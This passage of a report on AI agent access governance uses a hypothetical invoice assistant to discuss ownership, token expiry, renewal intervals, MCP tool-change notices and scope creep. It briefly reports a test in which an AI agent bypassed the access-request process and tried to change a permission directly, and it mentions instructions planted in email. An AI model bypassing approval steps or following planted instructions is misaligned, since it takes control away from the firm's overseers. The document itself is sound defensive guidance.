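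Naming an owner is harder for shared agents. According to Wing's article, these agents are the highest risk because they often have broad, lasting permissions and no clear owner. The firm can choose one manager, who will answer for uses that other departments understand better. A committee brings in more knowledge, but each member may wait for another to act. Splitting the agent gives each part an owner who knows the work, but requires more accounts and records. For the invoice assistant, it makes sense to split off the staff's questions about payment dates.

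The invoice firm has some responsibility for a vendor's agent, although Wing's article describes accountability as clear because the vendor owns the agent. The vendor answers for how it builds and protects the product, but it can't decide whether the firm still needs the agent or which folder to connect. The firm also keeps its own duties under data protection law, and it may have to revoke its own API keys, as some of Salesloft's customers did after the Drift breach.

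A vendor's agent needs an owner inside the firm and a contact at the vendor. The owner has to answer for software they can't inspect, and may be able to stop the agent only by disconnecting a product that other people use. If the vendor won't explain what a connection reaches, the owner should write "unknown" in the record, because an empty field looks like a finding that the connection reaches nothing.

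### When the owner leaves

If Hughes resigns, the assistant will keep working because it has its own account. An agent that runs under an employee's account may stop when the firm closes that account, so the firm may be tempted to keep it open. That would leave all of the former employee's access in use, with nobody responsible for it.

The firm could automatically pass ownership to Hughes's manager, the finance director. Payments would continue, but the finance director may not know the daily work well enough to spot an error. The firm could instead suspend the assistant until someone accepts ownership in writing. That is safer, but suppliers may have to wait for their money. As a compromise, Price could take over for a fixed period, say 30 days, after which the assistant stops unless a new owner has signed the record. This works only if the firm has chosen a real deputy and someone in human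 resources knows that Hughes owned an agent. The firm can add "agents owned" to its checklist for departing staff.

### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a service for managing agents' accounts, has fields for the people responsible for an agent, but its terms differ from those used here. Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, and "sponsor" for the person who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the business still needs it. In Entra, Hughes would be a sponsor and Shah an owner. Microsoft requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent identity, but owners are optional, and an owner can be another program.

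A sponsor can disable an agent identity, change its sponsors, and delete it, though an owner can reverse the deletion. Microsoft's page is inconsistent about whether a sponsor can re-enable a disabled agent. One passage includes enabling among a sponsor's powers, and another reserves re-enabling for owners. A firm should test this, preferably before an incident.

An agent can have a sponsor that nobody chose. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor, so the field may only show who created the agent. A sponsor can also be a group, in which case every member has the sponsor's powers. Entra accepts groups whose membership follows a rule, such as everyone with a certain job title. If Hughes left, whoever took over that job title would join the group automatically, but might never have heard of the assistant.

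An agent may also have a user account, for services designed for people, and that account can have its own sponsors. These sponsors can request access for the account but can't change it directly. If the firm named Hughes as a sponsor only on the user account, the record would list a sponsor who couldn't stop the agent.

### What other standards can hold

Rich Authorization Requests, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let an application request access through a structured description instead of a scope name. Each description has a type and can list the permitted actions, the kinds of data, the location of the service and the identifier of a resource. One example in the standard describes a payment by its amount, payee and the payee's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, attributes the standard to concern about scopes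 that are too coarse and never change. If the accounting system supported the standard, the firm could replace "create draft payments" with permission to draft up to £5,000 for one named supplier. But each service defines the types it accepts and must refuse the rest, so the firm can't add its own fields to a vendor's system.

OAuth Grant Management, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, gives each grant an identifier. The application that holds the grant can use the identifier to look up what the grant contains, replace the grant or revoke it. Because these powers belong to the application, Hughes would need another way to cut off the invoice assistant if somebody had taken it over.

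The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider SCIM a potential way to do the same for agents, but note that it provides neither authentication nor authorization. Ordinary SCIM entries have fields for an account's status, groups and roles. Drafts submitted to the IETF would give agents their own type of entry, so directories don't have to treat them as users. Because these are drafts, the firm has to check what its directory and suppliers support.

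| Part of the record | Where a firm could hold it |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity | SCIM or Entra Agent ID |
| Mandate | A free-text description, if the product has one |
| Exact grants | RFC 9396 or Grant Management, where the service supports them; Entra for Microsoft's services |
| Owner and deputy | Entra, as sponsors |
| Technical administrator | Entra, as an owner |
| Steps to revoke | Grant Management can end a grant, SCIM can deactivate an account and Entra can disable an agent |
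| Paths of indirect reach | None of the four |
| People within reach | None of the four |
| Conflicting duties | None of the four |
| Renewal condition | None of the four |
| Version of the reach map | None of the four |

A sign-in service can show that the assistant may write to the Finance folder, but it has no information about a nightly job in the accounting system. The firm therefore needs a separate document, linked to the directory by the agent's identity. Copying the grants from each service is better than retyping them from memory. If the record and the service differ, the service's version determines what the agent can do, and the owner has to find out why they differ.

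### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised roles. Organisations should compare the registry with the agents that are running and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. People then have a strong reason to keep the registry up to date, since an unregistered agent doesn't work. The agencies also want policies that define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Agents should not pass on authority without approval unless the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

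The guidance doesn't list which fields to record, and a registry of identities and roles alone would not include the portal or the supplier list. Its stricter recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads payroll data and can influence bank details doesn't meet that standard. Moving the three files would bring the firm closer to it, though drafting payments may still exceed the limit.

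In its February 2026 concept paper, which consists mostly of questions, NIST invited comments on which details are essential to an agent's identity, whether they should be fixed or change with the task, and how to tie an agent to a human who authorises its actions. NIST received more than 600 responses and concluded in the August blog post that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

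NIST followed with ten design tenets on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for agents that can be traced to whoever launched them. Whoever launches an agent is its creator but may not be its owner, so a firm that records only the launch could have nobody to answer for the agent a year later. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is due at the end of the project. It will draw on a demonstration that was still being planned in November, according to the abstract of a talk by Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

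Microsoft's July guidance is closest to a list of fields. It advises teams to document four things:

1. A dedicated identity for the agent, with a named owner and an explicit purpose.
2. Roles that match single tasks and cover only the resources and data the agent needs.
3. The tools and actions the agent may use.
4. Logs that show what happened, under whose authority and what changed.

It also recommends a new approval whenever the workflow changes materially, and tools that examine an agent's permissions in combination. Its "named owner" is a person who handles approvals and incidents. Someone who follows this advice by filling in Entra's owner field may name a developer instead, because Entra uses "owner" for the technical role.

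### How many organisations keep such records

No survey found for this report measures how many organisations keep a grant record with an owner, an expiry and a reach map, and the available figures cover only parts of such a record. In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 418 IT and security professionals, 82 percent had discovered agents they didn't know about. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 41 percent had done so more than once and that only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells software for managing the identities of agents and other programs, commissioned the survey.

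Confidence is a poor guide to whether the records exist. In the same survey, 68 percent were confident that they could monitor their agents. In the survey of 228 professionals, 57 percent had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was appropriately limited, yet most agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The Cloud Security Alliance ran both surveys in January 2026, and both rely on what respondents knew about their own organisations. Respondents can't report agents that nobody has found, so the true share of organisations with unknown agents may be higher than 82 percent.

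## Setting an expiry that takes effect

An expiry takes effect when the services an agent uses start refusing its requests. The invoice assistant's record gives 7 June 2027 as the end of its mandate, but that date exists only in the firm's own document. On 8 June the mail, file and accounting services will still accept the assistant's requests unless someone has changed a setting in each of them.

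### Four clocks

An agent's access involves four separate time limits. When people say an agent has "one-hour access", they usually mean that one token lasts an hour, but the permission behind the token may have no end date.

| Clock | What ends when it runs out | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The ability to make requests with that token | Usually 60 to 90 minutes, for mail and files |
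| Refresh token | The ability to get new access tokens without a user signing in | None, because it signs in with its own ID and secret |
| Role assignment, or a user's authorization | The permission on the service | No end date unless Shah sets one |
| Mandate | The firm's decision that the agent should do this work | 7 June 2027 |

The accounting system's API key is outside the first two clocks, since it works until someone deletes it.

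Using a refresh token doesn't extend the permission behind it. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) is a draft standard that would let sign-in services tell applications when the token and the permission each expire. In its example, a user grants access for 10 days, and the sign-in service cancels any refresh token that goes unused for 7 days. If the application refreshes on day 2, it has another 7 days to use the token and 8 days of permission left. If it refreshes again on day 7, both limits are 3 days, because the token must not outlast the permission.

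Without the user's 10-day limit, an application that refreshed every week would never lose access. Microsoft's defaults allow this because they cancel a refresh token after 90 days without use but set its maximum age to "Until-revoked". An agent that acts for a user every night might use 365 access tokens in a year, each valid for about 75 minutes, and never come near the 90-day limit. The invoice assistant also keeps its access, by using its secret to request new tokens.

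Short-lived access tokens are still useful because they limit how long an agent can continue after someone revokes its access. Services can check some tokens without consulting a database, and *Access Token Lifetime* explains that nobody can revoke such a token directly. A short lifetime makes the application request a new token sooner, and the service can refuse. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps tokens at one hour for this reason. If someone stole an 8-hour token, its staff could not cut off the thief until the token expired.

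If Hughes disables the assistant's account at 2 pm on a Sunday, a token issued a minute earlier could therefore work until almost 3.30 pm. Microsoft also has a feature called continuous access evaluation, which lets tokens last 24 to 28 hours but ends them almost immediately when someone disables the account. Both the application and the service have to support it. The steps for revoking the assistant's access should include the delay that applies.

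### Default lifetimes at four services

The defaults below come mainly from documentation by Microsoft, Google, GitHub (*Token expiration and revocation* and *Refreshing user access tokens*) and Slack (*Using token rotation*). Google's six-month rule comes from WorkOS's *Refresh token behavior across fourteen providers* (2026). WorkOS, which sells a service that stores refresh tokens, checked its table against the providers' documentation in August 2026. The one-hour figure for Google comes from a forum answer, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, which adds that service accounts can have up to 12 hours.

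| Service | Access token | Refresh token |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | 60 to 90 minutes, or 24 to 28 hours with continuous access evaluation | Lapses after 90 days unused; no maximum age |
| Google | 1 hour | Lapses after six months unused; no fixed maximum age. Most external apps still in testing get 7 days |
| GitHub Apps | 8 hours, or no expiry if the app's owner chooses that | Six months, with a new one at each refresh |
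| Slack | No expiry, or 12 hours with token rotation on | Works once, with a new one at each refresh |

None of these defaults ends an agent's access while the agent keeps using it, except in special cases such as apps in testing. WorkOS also found no documented lifetime for refresh tokens at Salesforce, the service at the centre of the Drift thefts.

Users may think they have ended an agent's access when they haven't. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) points out that signing out of Google leaves an application's refresh token working. Changing a Google password cancels a refresh token that covers Gmail, but at Microsoft the refresh token of an application that runs on a server keeps working after users change their own passwords. It also keeps working if an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, but not if the administrator resets it in the Entra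 admin center.

Explicit revocation is more reliable, but it has to remove the app's authorization or installation rather than a single token. When a user withdraws an app's authorization at GitHub, all its tokens stop working. Uninstalling an app from Slack does the same. But if an administrator revokes only one token of a Slack app that uses token rotation, the app stays installed and can still get new tokens.

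### Choosing the interval

Suppose the assistant works for 20 minutes a night. In a 30-day month, it works 10 of 720 hours, so it uses its access for 1.4 percent of the time that access is open.

The firm also has to decide how often a mandate should come up for renewal. If the need for a grant is equally likely to end at any moment in a renewal interval of T days, the access stays open for an average of T/2 days after the need ends. N grants require N × 365/T renewals a year. The last column assumes that each renewal takes ten minutes.

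| Interval | Average time open after the need ends | Renewals a year for 40 grants | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 162 | 27 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 487 | 81 hours |

If ten of the 40 grants lose their purpose during the year, the shorter interval prevents 300 days of unneeded access but requires about 325 more renewals. That is less than a day per extra renewal, which is little benefit for the work if the agent reads a meeting-room calendar, but may be worthwhile if it can influence bank details.

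A simple cost model helps to compare the two. Let c be the cost of a renewal, λ the chance that the need ends during the year, and h the expected harm from each day of unneeded access. The yearly cost of a grant is roughly

365c/T + λhT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(730c/(λh)). Under this model, a grant has to be nine times as harmful to justify cutting its interval from 90 days to 30. The firm can't measure h precisely, but the weights on its reach map give a rough ratio. If 90 days suits the assistant once Shah has moved the files and its weighted radius is 10, then about 61 days would suit it while the radius is still 22.

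The firm can also set different intervals for different grants. Renewing the ten most dangerous grants every 30 days and the other 30 every 90 days takes about 243 renewals a year, half as many as renewing all 40 every 30 days. If the firm knows the last day a grant will be needed, such as the final day of a three-week audit, it should use that date as the expiry.

### Date, task, request or event

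An expiry doesn't have to be a date.

| Access ends | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a date | Continuing work, such as invoices | Stays open if the need ends early |
| When a task finishes | Work with a clear end, such as an audit | Something has to report that the task is over |
| After one request | Rare actions with serious consequences | Takes a person's attention every time |
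| After an event, such as the owner's departure | Changes that nobody can schedule | Fails if nobody passes on the news |

In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, a task ends on day 10, the employee behind it leaves on day 30 and the token expires on day 90. If access lasts until the token expires, it stays open for 80 days after the task ends. Ending access when the employee leaves reduces that to 20 days, and ending it when the task ends leaves none.

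In a 2026 survey by 1Password, 40 percent of the developers gave agents access that nobody revoked when a task was complete. The full sample was 1,000 IT, security and engineering professionals at US companies with at least 250 employees, surveyed between 26 May and 3 June (Waxell, *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data*, 2026). The 40 percent is a share of developers, so it doesn't show what proportion of agents or companies have persistent access. Some of the unrevoked access may serve recurring work. 1Password has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells software for managing passwords and access. In July it launched a product that creates an account for a specific task and deletes it afterwards (Mitchell, *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents*, 2026).

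The agent shouldn't be the only one to report that its task is over, since a misled agent could keep the task open. A cautious firm also sets an end date and removes access on that date or when the task ends, whichever comes first. It should not rely on unused tokens expiring, because an agent can sign in every night long after people have stopped reading its output.

### Temporary elevation

The assistant needs to create drafts during only part of the night. Microsoft advises giving an agent a small permanent role, adding higher privileges for the workflow that needs them, and then automatically returning it to the smaller role. The agent keeps the same identity, so the firm doesn't need a new account for each task.

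At the invoice firm, a scheduler that the assistant can't control could add the permission to create drafts at 2 am and remove it at 2.20 am, even if the run fails. The accounting system would have to support this. Microsoft warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice if it doesn't end automatically.

A thief who stole the assistant's credentials at noon would have to wait until 2 am to draft a payment. The twenty-minute window may be long enough, since the intruder in the Drift thefts copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Elevation offers even less protection against an instruction planted in an email, because the assistant reads the mail and drafts the payments in the same run.

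### Authority for one request

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an AI agent that could file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly.

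Vuppala's solution is to authorise a single request. In his hypothetical example, an employee, Emily, wants to view a dashboard. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and when she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting one request for viewing access. This authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. The request system compares the submission with the record and accepts it once. If the connection fails after the system has saved the request, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard or level of access needs a new confirmation.

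The invoice firm could use this for the first payment to a changed bank account. A clerk would confirm one draft of £4,800 to one account number, and the accounting system would accept that draft only once, so a retry could not create a duplicate. A draft for £48,000 would need a new confirmation. The agent must not be able to click the approval button itself, so for higher-risk requests Vuppala recommends proof that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap on the person's own device. Requiring this for every draft would encourage the reflex approvals that Jarmak warns about.

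### Renewals that nobody reads

Short intervals help only if the people renewing the grants notice which ones have lost their purpose. Suppose a reviewer catches an unneeded grant with probability q at each renewal and otherwise extends it for another T days. The average time it stays open after the need ends is then

T/2 + T(1 − q)/q.

With a 30-day interval and a reviewer who catches half of the unneeded grants, this comes to 15 + 30 = 45 days. A reviewer who misses nothing gets the same 45 days with a 90-day interval, which requires a third as many renewals.

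*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports expert interviews and a user study of choice defaults, the answers that software selects in advance. The defaults saved time and reduced stress, but the paper concludes that improving the overall quality of reviews requires more advanced means. Two of its four authors work at the software company Nexis. The study covers access reviews in general, so it doesn't measure how often owners renew an agent's access without reading the record.

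Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains that an administrator can have users lose access automatically if the reviewer doesn't respond. The firm would have to check whether this works for the assistant's account, but the same rule is sensible for any grant record. It prevents a grant from being renewed just because nobody responded, though Hughes could still click "approve" without reading. The assistant's renewal condition makes careless approval harder because it requires a new trace with no path to the supplier list.

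### Dates that no service enforces

An administrator can set a time limit and still leave the access open. On a Google Cloud forum, the user kazuki_hirano reported setting a 16-hour session limit, but a refresh token for sending mail through Gmail worked several days later. Google's Cloud session control applies to the cloud console, Google's command-line tools and other applications that request the Cloud Platform scope. It would not cover a mail connection without that scope, which probably explains why the token kept working.

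Expiry settings can fail in other ways too. In Microsoft's system, an organisation's own token lifetime policy overrides a lifetime set for one application. On GitHub, turning on expiry for an app doesn't affect its existing tokens, which stay valid until someone deletes them.

The record should therefore state how each grant will end. For the assistant, Shah could schedule the service to disable svc-invoice at the end of 7 June. If the accounting system can't set an API key to expire, Price needs a reminder to delete invoice-01 by hand that day. On 8 June someone should check that each service rejects the old credentials.

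### Work that stops and copies that remain

A firm that enforces its expiry dates has to prepare for interruptions when access expires. Watson notes that these affect background applications most, because no user is present to renew the access. Waxell reports that a network administrator in the 1Password survey described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. The error message may not identify the problem, since WorkOS points out that many different token failures produce the same "invalid_grant" code. *Access Token Lifetime* observes that developers strongly prefer tokens that don't expire, and experiences like these may be why.

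Hughes should get her first reminder on 24 May, two weeks before the expiry, because the renewal needs a new trace. If she misses the deadline, the invoices will stay in the mailbox and the clerks can enter them by hand. The firm should plan for that delay rather than extend the grant automatically, which would make the expiry meaningless.

Ending the assistant's access also doesn't remove what it has already copied. PromptQL, which sells a platform for connecting agents to company data, notes that agents sometimes write intermediate files and may leave a credential in a command history. Its own platform stores conversations, indexes and a shared wiki. The invoice firm needs to keep the filed invoices but has no reason to keep salary figures in the assistant's old conversations. The record should list where such copies are, including any a vendor holds, and who will delete them.

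## Keeping the map true when connectors are added or change

The invoice assistant's mandate runs until 7 June 2027, but its reach map describes what the tracer found on 3 March. In between, people will save files, change jobs and update software. Some of these changes will extend what the assistant can reach even if its three grants stay the same.

### Changes that make a map wrong

| Change | Who could notice | Signal |
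|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a connector | The person who approves it | A consent screen or a request for a key |
| An old connector gets a wider scope | The person who approves it | A new consent request, often after an error about missing scopes |
| A connector's tools change behind the same name | Whoever runs the agent's software | A notice that the tool list has changed, if the software asked for such notices |
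| A server moves to another host | The vendor, or anyone who compares the old and new addresses | A new address in the server's public listing |
| Someone saves new data in a folder the agent can read | The people who use the folder | A new file in the folder's history |
| An account, group or user gets a different role | Human resources and the directory's administrators | A change in the directory |
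| A tool gives different answers under the same definition | Staff who know what the answer should be | None, unless someone compares answers |

Only the first two changes normally involve a consent, so a firm that updates its maps only when it approves a permission will miss the others. The people best placed to notice these other changes often don't know that an agent is involved. Suppose Shah moves the payroll file out of the Finance folder in March, and in April the payroll clerk saves the new month's file in the old place out of habit. The assistant can then read salaries again under the same grant. Naming the folder "Finance (invoice assistant reads this)" takes almost no effort and might have warned the clerk.

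Role changes can be just as easy to miss. If an administrator opens the contracts archive to the Finance group so that the accountants can use it, an agent in that group gains access too.

### Adding team chat

On 15 March, a week into the mandate, Hughes asks to connect the assistant to the firm's team chat so it can tell staff when a supplier has been paid. Shah has until 19 March to move the payroll file and has not done it yet.

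This takes the assistant from three connectors to four. Since n connectors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the pairs to review rise from three to six. In general, adding one connector to n creates n new pairs, one with each connector already there:

(n + 1)n/2 − n(n − 1)/2 = n

For the assistant, the three new pairs are:

| New pair | What the two allow together |
|---|---|
| Chat and mail | Text from a stranger's email could appear in a staff channel under the assistant's name |
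| Chat and files | The assistant could post files from the Finance folder, and a chat message could lead it to change or delete them |
| Chat and accounting | Anyone in the channel could ask for a draft payment |

The second pair is the most urgent. Suppose only the 12 staff who can edit the Finance folder can open it. With chat connected, the assistant could post the payroll file in a channel that all 200 staff read. Any of them could already get salary figures from the assistant, but each would have to ask. A post would reach everyone at once and remain visible to people who join later. If the channel has guests from other companies, the file would also leave the firm. The chat administrator sees only a request to post messages, and the folder's permissions don't change, so neither the chat settings nor the file settings would show the problem.

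Doyle, who approves the assistant's grants, could delay the chat connection until Shah has moved the files, so that one new trace would cover both changes.

The tracer doesn't always have to repeat the whole trace. If a change only adds edges, everything on the old map is still reachable, and the search can continue from where the new edges start. If a change removes an edge, as moving the password file does, the tracer has to start over, because some of the old entries may have depended on that edge.

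Pairs also need another review when a connector changes. If one of n connectors gets new tools or a wider scope, the n − 1 pairs that include it may allow more than before. Four connectors that each change once a month require 4 × 3 × 12 = 144 pair reviews a year. Ten require 1,080, which is a good reason to remove connectors that nobody uses.

Reviewing every pair of connectors can still miss a path through three, such as the one from an email through the supplier spreadsheet to a draft payment. The fourth connector adds three new groups of three. The pair count is therefore the minimum number of reviews, and the search has to find the longer paths.

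### Notices of changed tools in MCP

An MCP server gives the agent's software, called the client, a list of tools with a description and an input format for each. The client passes the descriptions to the language model, which uses them to choose its actions. A new description can therefore change what an agent does even if its grants stay the same.

On 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a new version of the standard, in which clients have to opt in to each type of change notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a stream and lists the types it wants, and the server must not send any others. The server's first reply lists which of those types it supports and will send. Whoever sets up a connector should read that reply, because a client can ask for notices about tool changes and never get any. If the server runs on the same machine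 as the client and the connection drops, the client has to subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of the old subscription.

A server that supports the notices may not have to send them. An earlier version of the specification, quoted in GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint*, says only that it "should" do so.

The notice tells the client that the tool list has changed, but doesn't include the details. For example, sample code in Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, a page for developers, changes a tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it". The client must fetch the list again and compare it with a saved copy to detect that the report is now emailed.

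Clients can also reuse an old list until its lifetime ends or a notice arrives. Servers attach a lifetime to each list, which is five minutes in an example from the Model Context Protocol specification.

These rules get a new list to the client but don't require a person to approve it. Once the client has fetched the list, the agent can use the new tool unless the client's developers or the firm have added an approval step.

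Some clients have ignored the notices. *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user's post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, describes a test server that added a second tool and sent the notice. The user reports that the tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted, and that Claude Code behaved the same way. Both products may have changed since. The delay in adding the tool is not a safeguard, because the tool appears after the restart without anyone having reviewed it.

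The July version does make independent checks easier. Tool lists now come in a fixed order and, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), no longer vary between connections. Shah could run a small program every night that fetches each connector's list and compares it with the approved one, without relying on the assistant's own software.

### How a read-only role grows

In Microsoft's example, a read-only agent later gets permission to fix problems in a single large step. Access can also grow through steps so small that nobody thinks of any of them as a new decision.

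MCP has a procedure for such steps, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes. When an agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse with an "insufficient_scope" error that names the scopes required. In the specification's examples, one request needs files:read and a later one needs files:write. The client should then ask for a new token that covers both the scopes it requested before and the new ones. If Sₖ is the set it has requested so far and C the set named in the error, the next request is for

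Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ C.

The client keeps the old scopes in its request so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. But the set of scopes can only grow, because no step in the procedure reduces it when the task is over. The draft of the next version, as it appeared on the Model Context Protocol site at the end of October, keeps the same rule.

Suppose the firm moves staff questions about payment dates to a second agent, a payments helper, and gives it read-only access to the accounting system. The scope names are invented.

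| Month | Reason for the request | Scopes the helper then holds |
|---|---|---|
| April | Tell staff when a supplier will be paid | payments:read |
| May | Tell staff whom to call about a late payment | payments:read, suppliers:read |
| June | Record a supplier's complaint | The above and notes:write |
| July | Correct a wrong payment date | The above and payments:write |

Each request sounds reasonable and adds one line. If payments:write also covers amounts, an agent that takes questions from all 200 staff can change what the firm pays. The reviewer should compare July with April and with the written mandate, which covered only answering questions, because a comparison with June shows only permission to correct a date. The reviewer should also ask which old scopes the helper no longer needs, since the MCP procedure won't remove them.

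Whether a person sees each request depends on the sign-in service and the client. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a Cursor user reported that Cursor offered no way to approve an extra scope during a session. The user had to log out and go through the whole consent process again. People who have to do that may well approve everything at the start next time.

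Under the specification, agents that act for a user should try to get the wider scope. Agents that sign in as themselves, including the invoice assistant, may try or may give up immediately. The firm can therefore set the assistant to stop at the error and report it to Hughes instead of trying to widen its role.

This procedure doesn't cover every connector. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server running on the user's own machine should take its credentials from that machine's settings. If such a server has a powerful key and its developer adds a tool that uses more of the key's permissions, no scope error or consent request will appear.

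### Four studies of how often connectors change

Developers can publish MCP servers in an official public registry, where others look them up by name. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, observed this registry 120 times from 30 April to 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of the entries present at the start had changed in some way, and 3.3 percent had a new description.

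Among servers with enough observations, 75 percent never changed, and the 5 percent that changed most produced 61 percent of all changes. Bharti tested whether it would be enough to re-check only the servers that had changed most, by ranking servers on their past changes and counting later ones. Re-checking the top 5 percent caught only about 20 percent of the already known servers whose descriptions changed. It caught about 10 percent of all servers whose descriptions changed, because roughly half of those were new and had no history to rank.

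Servers that have changed their descriptions before are more likely to change them again, but checking only those servers misses most changes, because most come from the much larger group with no earlier changes. In Bharti's data, a server with an earlier change had a 13.8 percent chance of changing again in the next period, against 2.8 percent for the rest. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 known servers had changed before, they would produce about 7 changes and the other 950 about 27. Checking all 50 would therefore catch about 7 of 34 changes, or about a fifth.

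For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan took a census of the same registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those 8,900, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. For 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while a description or destination changed.

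The census also found 370 servers, 4.2 percent of those with several versions, that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes most of these were routine migrations. But nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify clients of the move if they have already installed the server. An installed client follows the move if it looks up the address by name, but not if it uses a stored address.

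Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. This is a correlation, and it rests on an automated scan. When a sample of the scan's findings was checked by hand, only 56 percent were confirmed. The scan found no planted instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, although it could have missed disguised ones. Most of the changes in the registry are probably ordinary software development.

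*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. The team also tested internet-hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent. The 515 servers were all ones the team could get running, so they may not represent the rest.

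Such changes can also make agents worse at their work. When Liu and colleagues simulated similar changes in 123 servers, GPT-5.4 completed 13.7 percent less of its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 14.4 percent less.

The smallest study, *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 published servers, fixed each server's version, and repeated the same requests eleven times over 77 days. Seven tools' answers changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with updated content. A fourth, which recommends Amazon documentation, gradually came to give entirely different answers at the same recorded version. The other three changed after a reinstall, because a component they relied on accepted a range of versions of another component, and the newer version worded its error messages differently. The team found no evidence of malice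 in any of the seven. With 59 read-only tools, the study can't give a reliable rate, but it shows that a server's answers can change even when its version is fixed.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it counted | Period | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Registry entries present at the start | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | Descriptions in those entries | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Kraishan | Servers with more than one version | First version to August 2026 | 51.1% |
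| Liu and colleagues | Tools in each server's first version | First version to latest | 54.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers from tools at fixed versions | 77 days | 11.9% (7 of 59) |

The share of registry entries that someone edited and the share of tools that responded differently are both 11.9 percent, but this is a coincidence.

Kraishan's percentages are high partly because they exclude servers with only one version, which offered nothing to compare. Of all 21,643 servers, 21.0 percent changed what they advertise and 1.7 percent moved host. The census also covers up to eleven months, while Bharti's figure covers one. Liu and colleagues count individual tools over periods that vary by server, so their 54.6 percent can't be converted to a monthly rate.

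The studies also differ in which changes they could detect. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, and Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records. A server's developer could add "and email it" to a tool's definition without altering the registry entry, and both registry studies would miss the edit. Liu and colleagues could see such an edit because they examined the tools in each version. Chen and colleagues would have seen it only if the tool's answers changed too.

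None of the four gives the chance that a particular firm's mail or accounting connector will change. Large vendors may update their connectors on a different schedule from the volunteers and small companies who publish many of the registry's servers. Still, the results show that a tool approved in March may not be the same in June.

### Hashes, sweeps, probes and closed lists

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
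|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to a hash of the tool's definition | A review whenever the text changes, and a blocked tool until then | New behaviour under the same definition, new data and changed roles |
| A full sweep at regular intervals | Re-reading everything, changed or not | Changes between sweeps, and anything the sweep doesn't read |
| Behavioural probes | A trusted set of answers, and up to hundreds of requests per tool | Effects that don't show in the answer, and inputs that no probe tries |
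| A closed list of connectors | Staff can't add connectors they would find useful | Changes inside a connector already on the list |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different code. At approval, the firm stores a hash of each tool's name, description and input format. If a tool's hash later changes, the software blocks that tool until someone approves the new definition. Because each tool has its own hash, one edit doesn't block the whole connector. Kraishan also recommends recording the server's host and asking for consent again if it changes, which would catch the 370 moves that a definition hash would miss.

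The check takes almost no computing power, so the main burden is the time people spend reviewing changes. Bharti measured about two changed descriptions a day for every 1,000 registry entries. At that rate, a firm with 40 connectors would see about 30 a year, though full tool definitions may change more or less often. Many edits will only fix a spelling mistake, so reviewers are likely to start approving changes without reading them closely. The hash also has to treat spacing consistently. In Bharti's own system, a check that handled spacing inconsistently wrongly reported 34 of 781 records as out of date.

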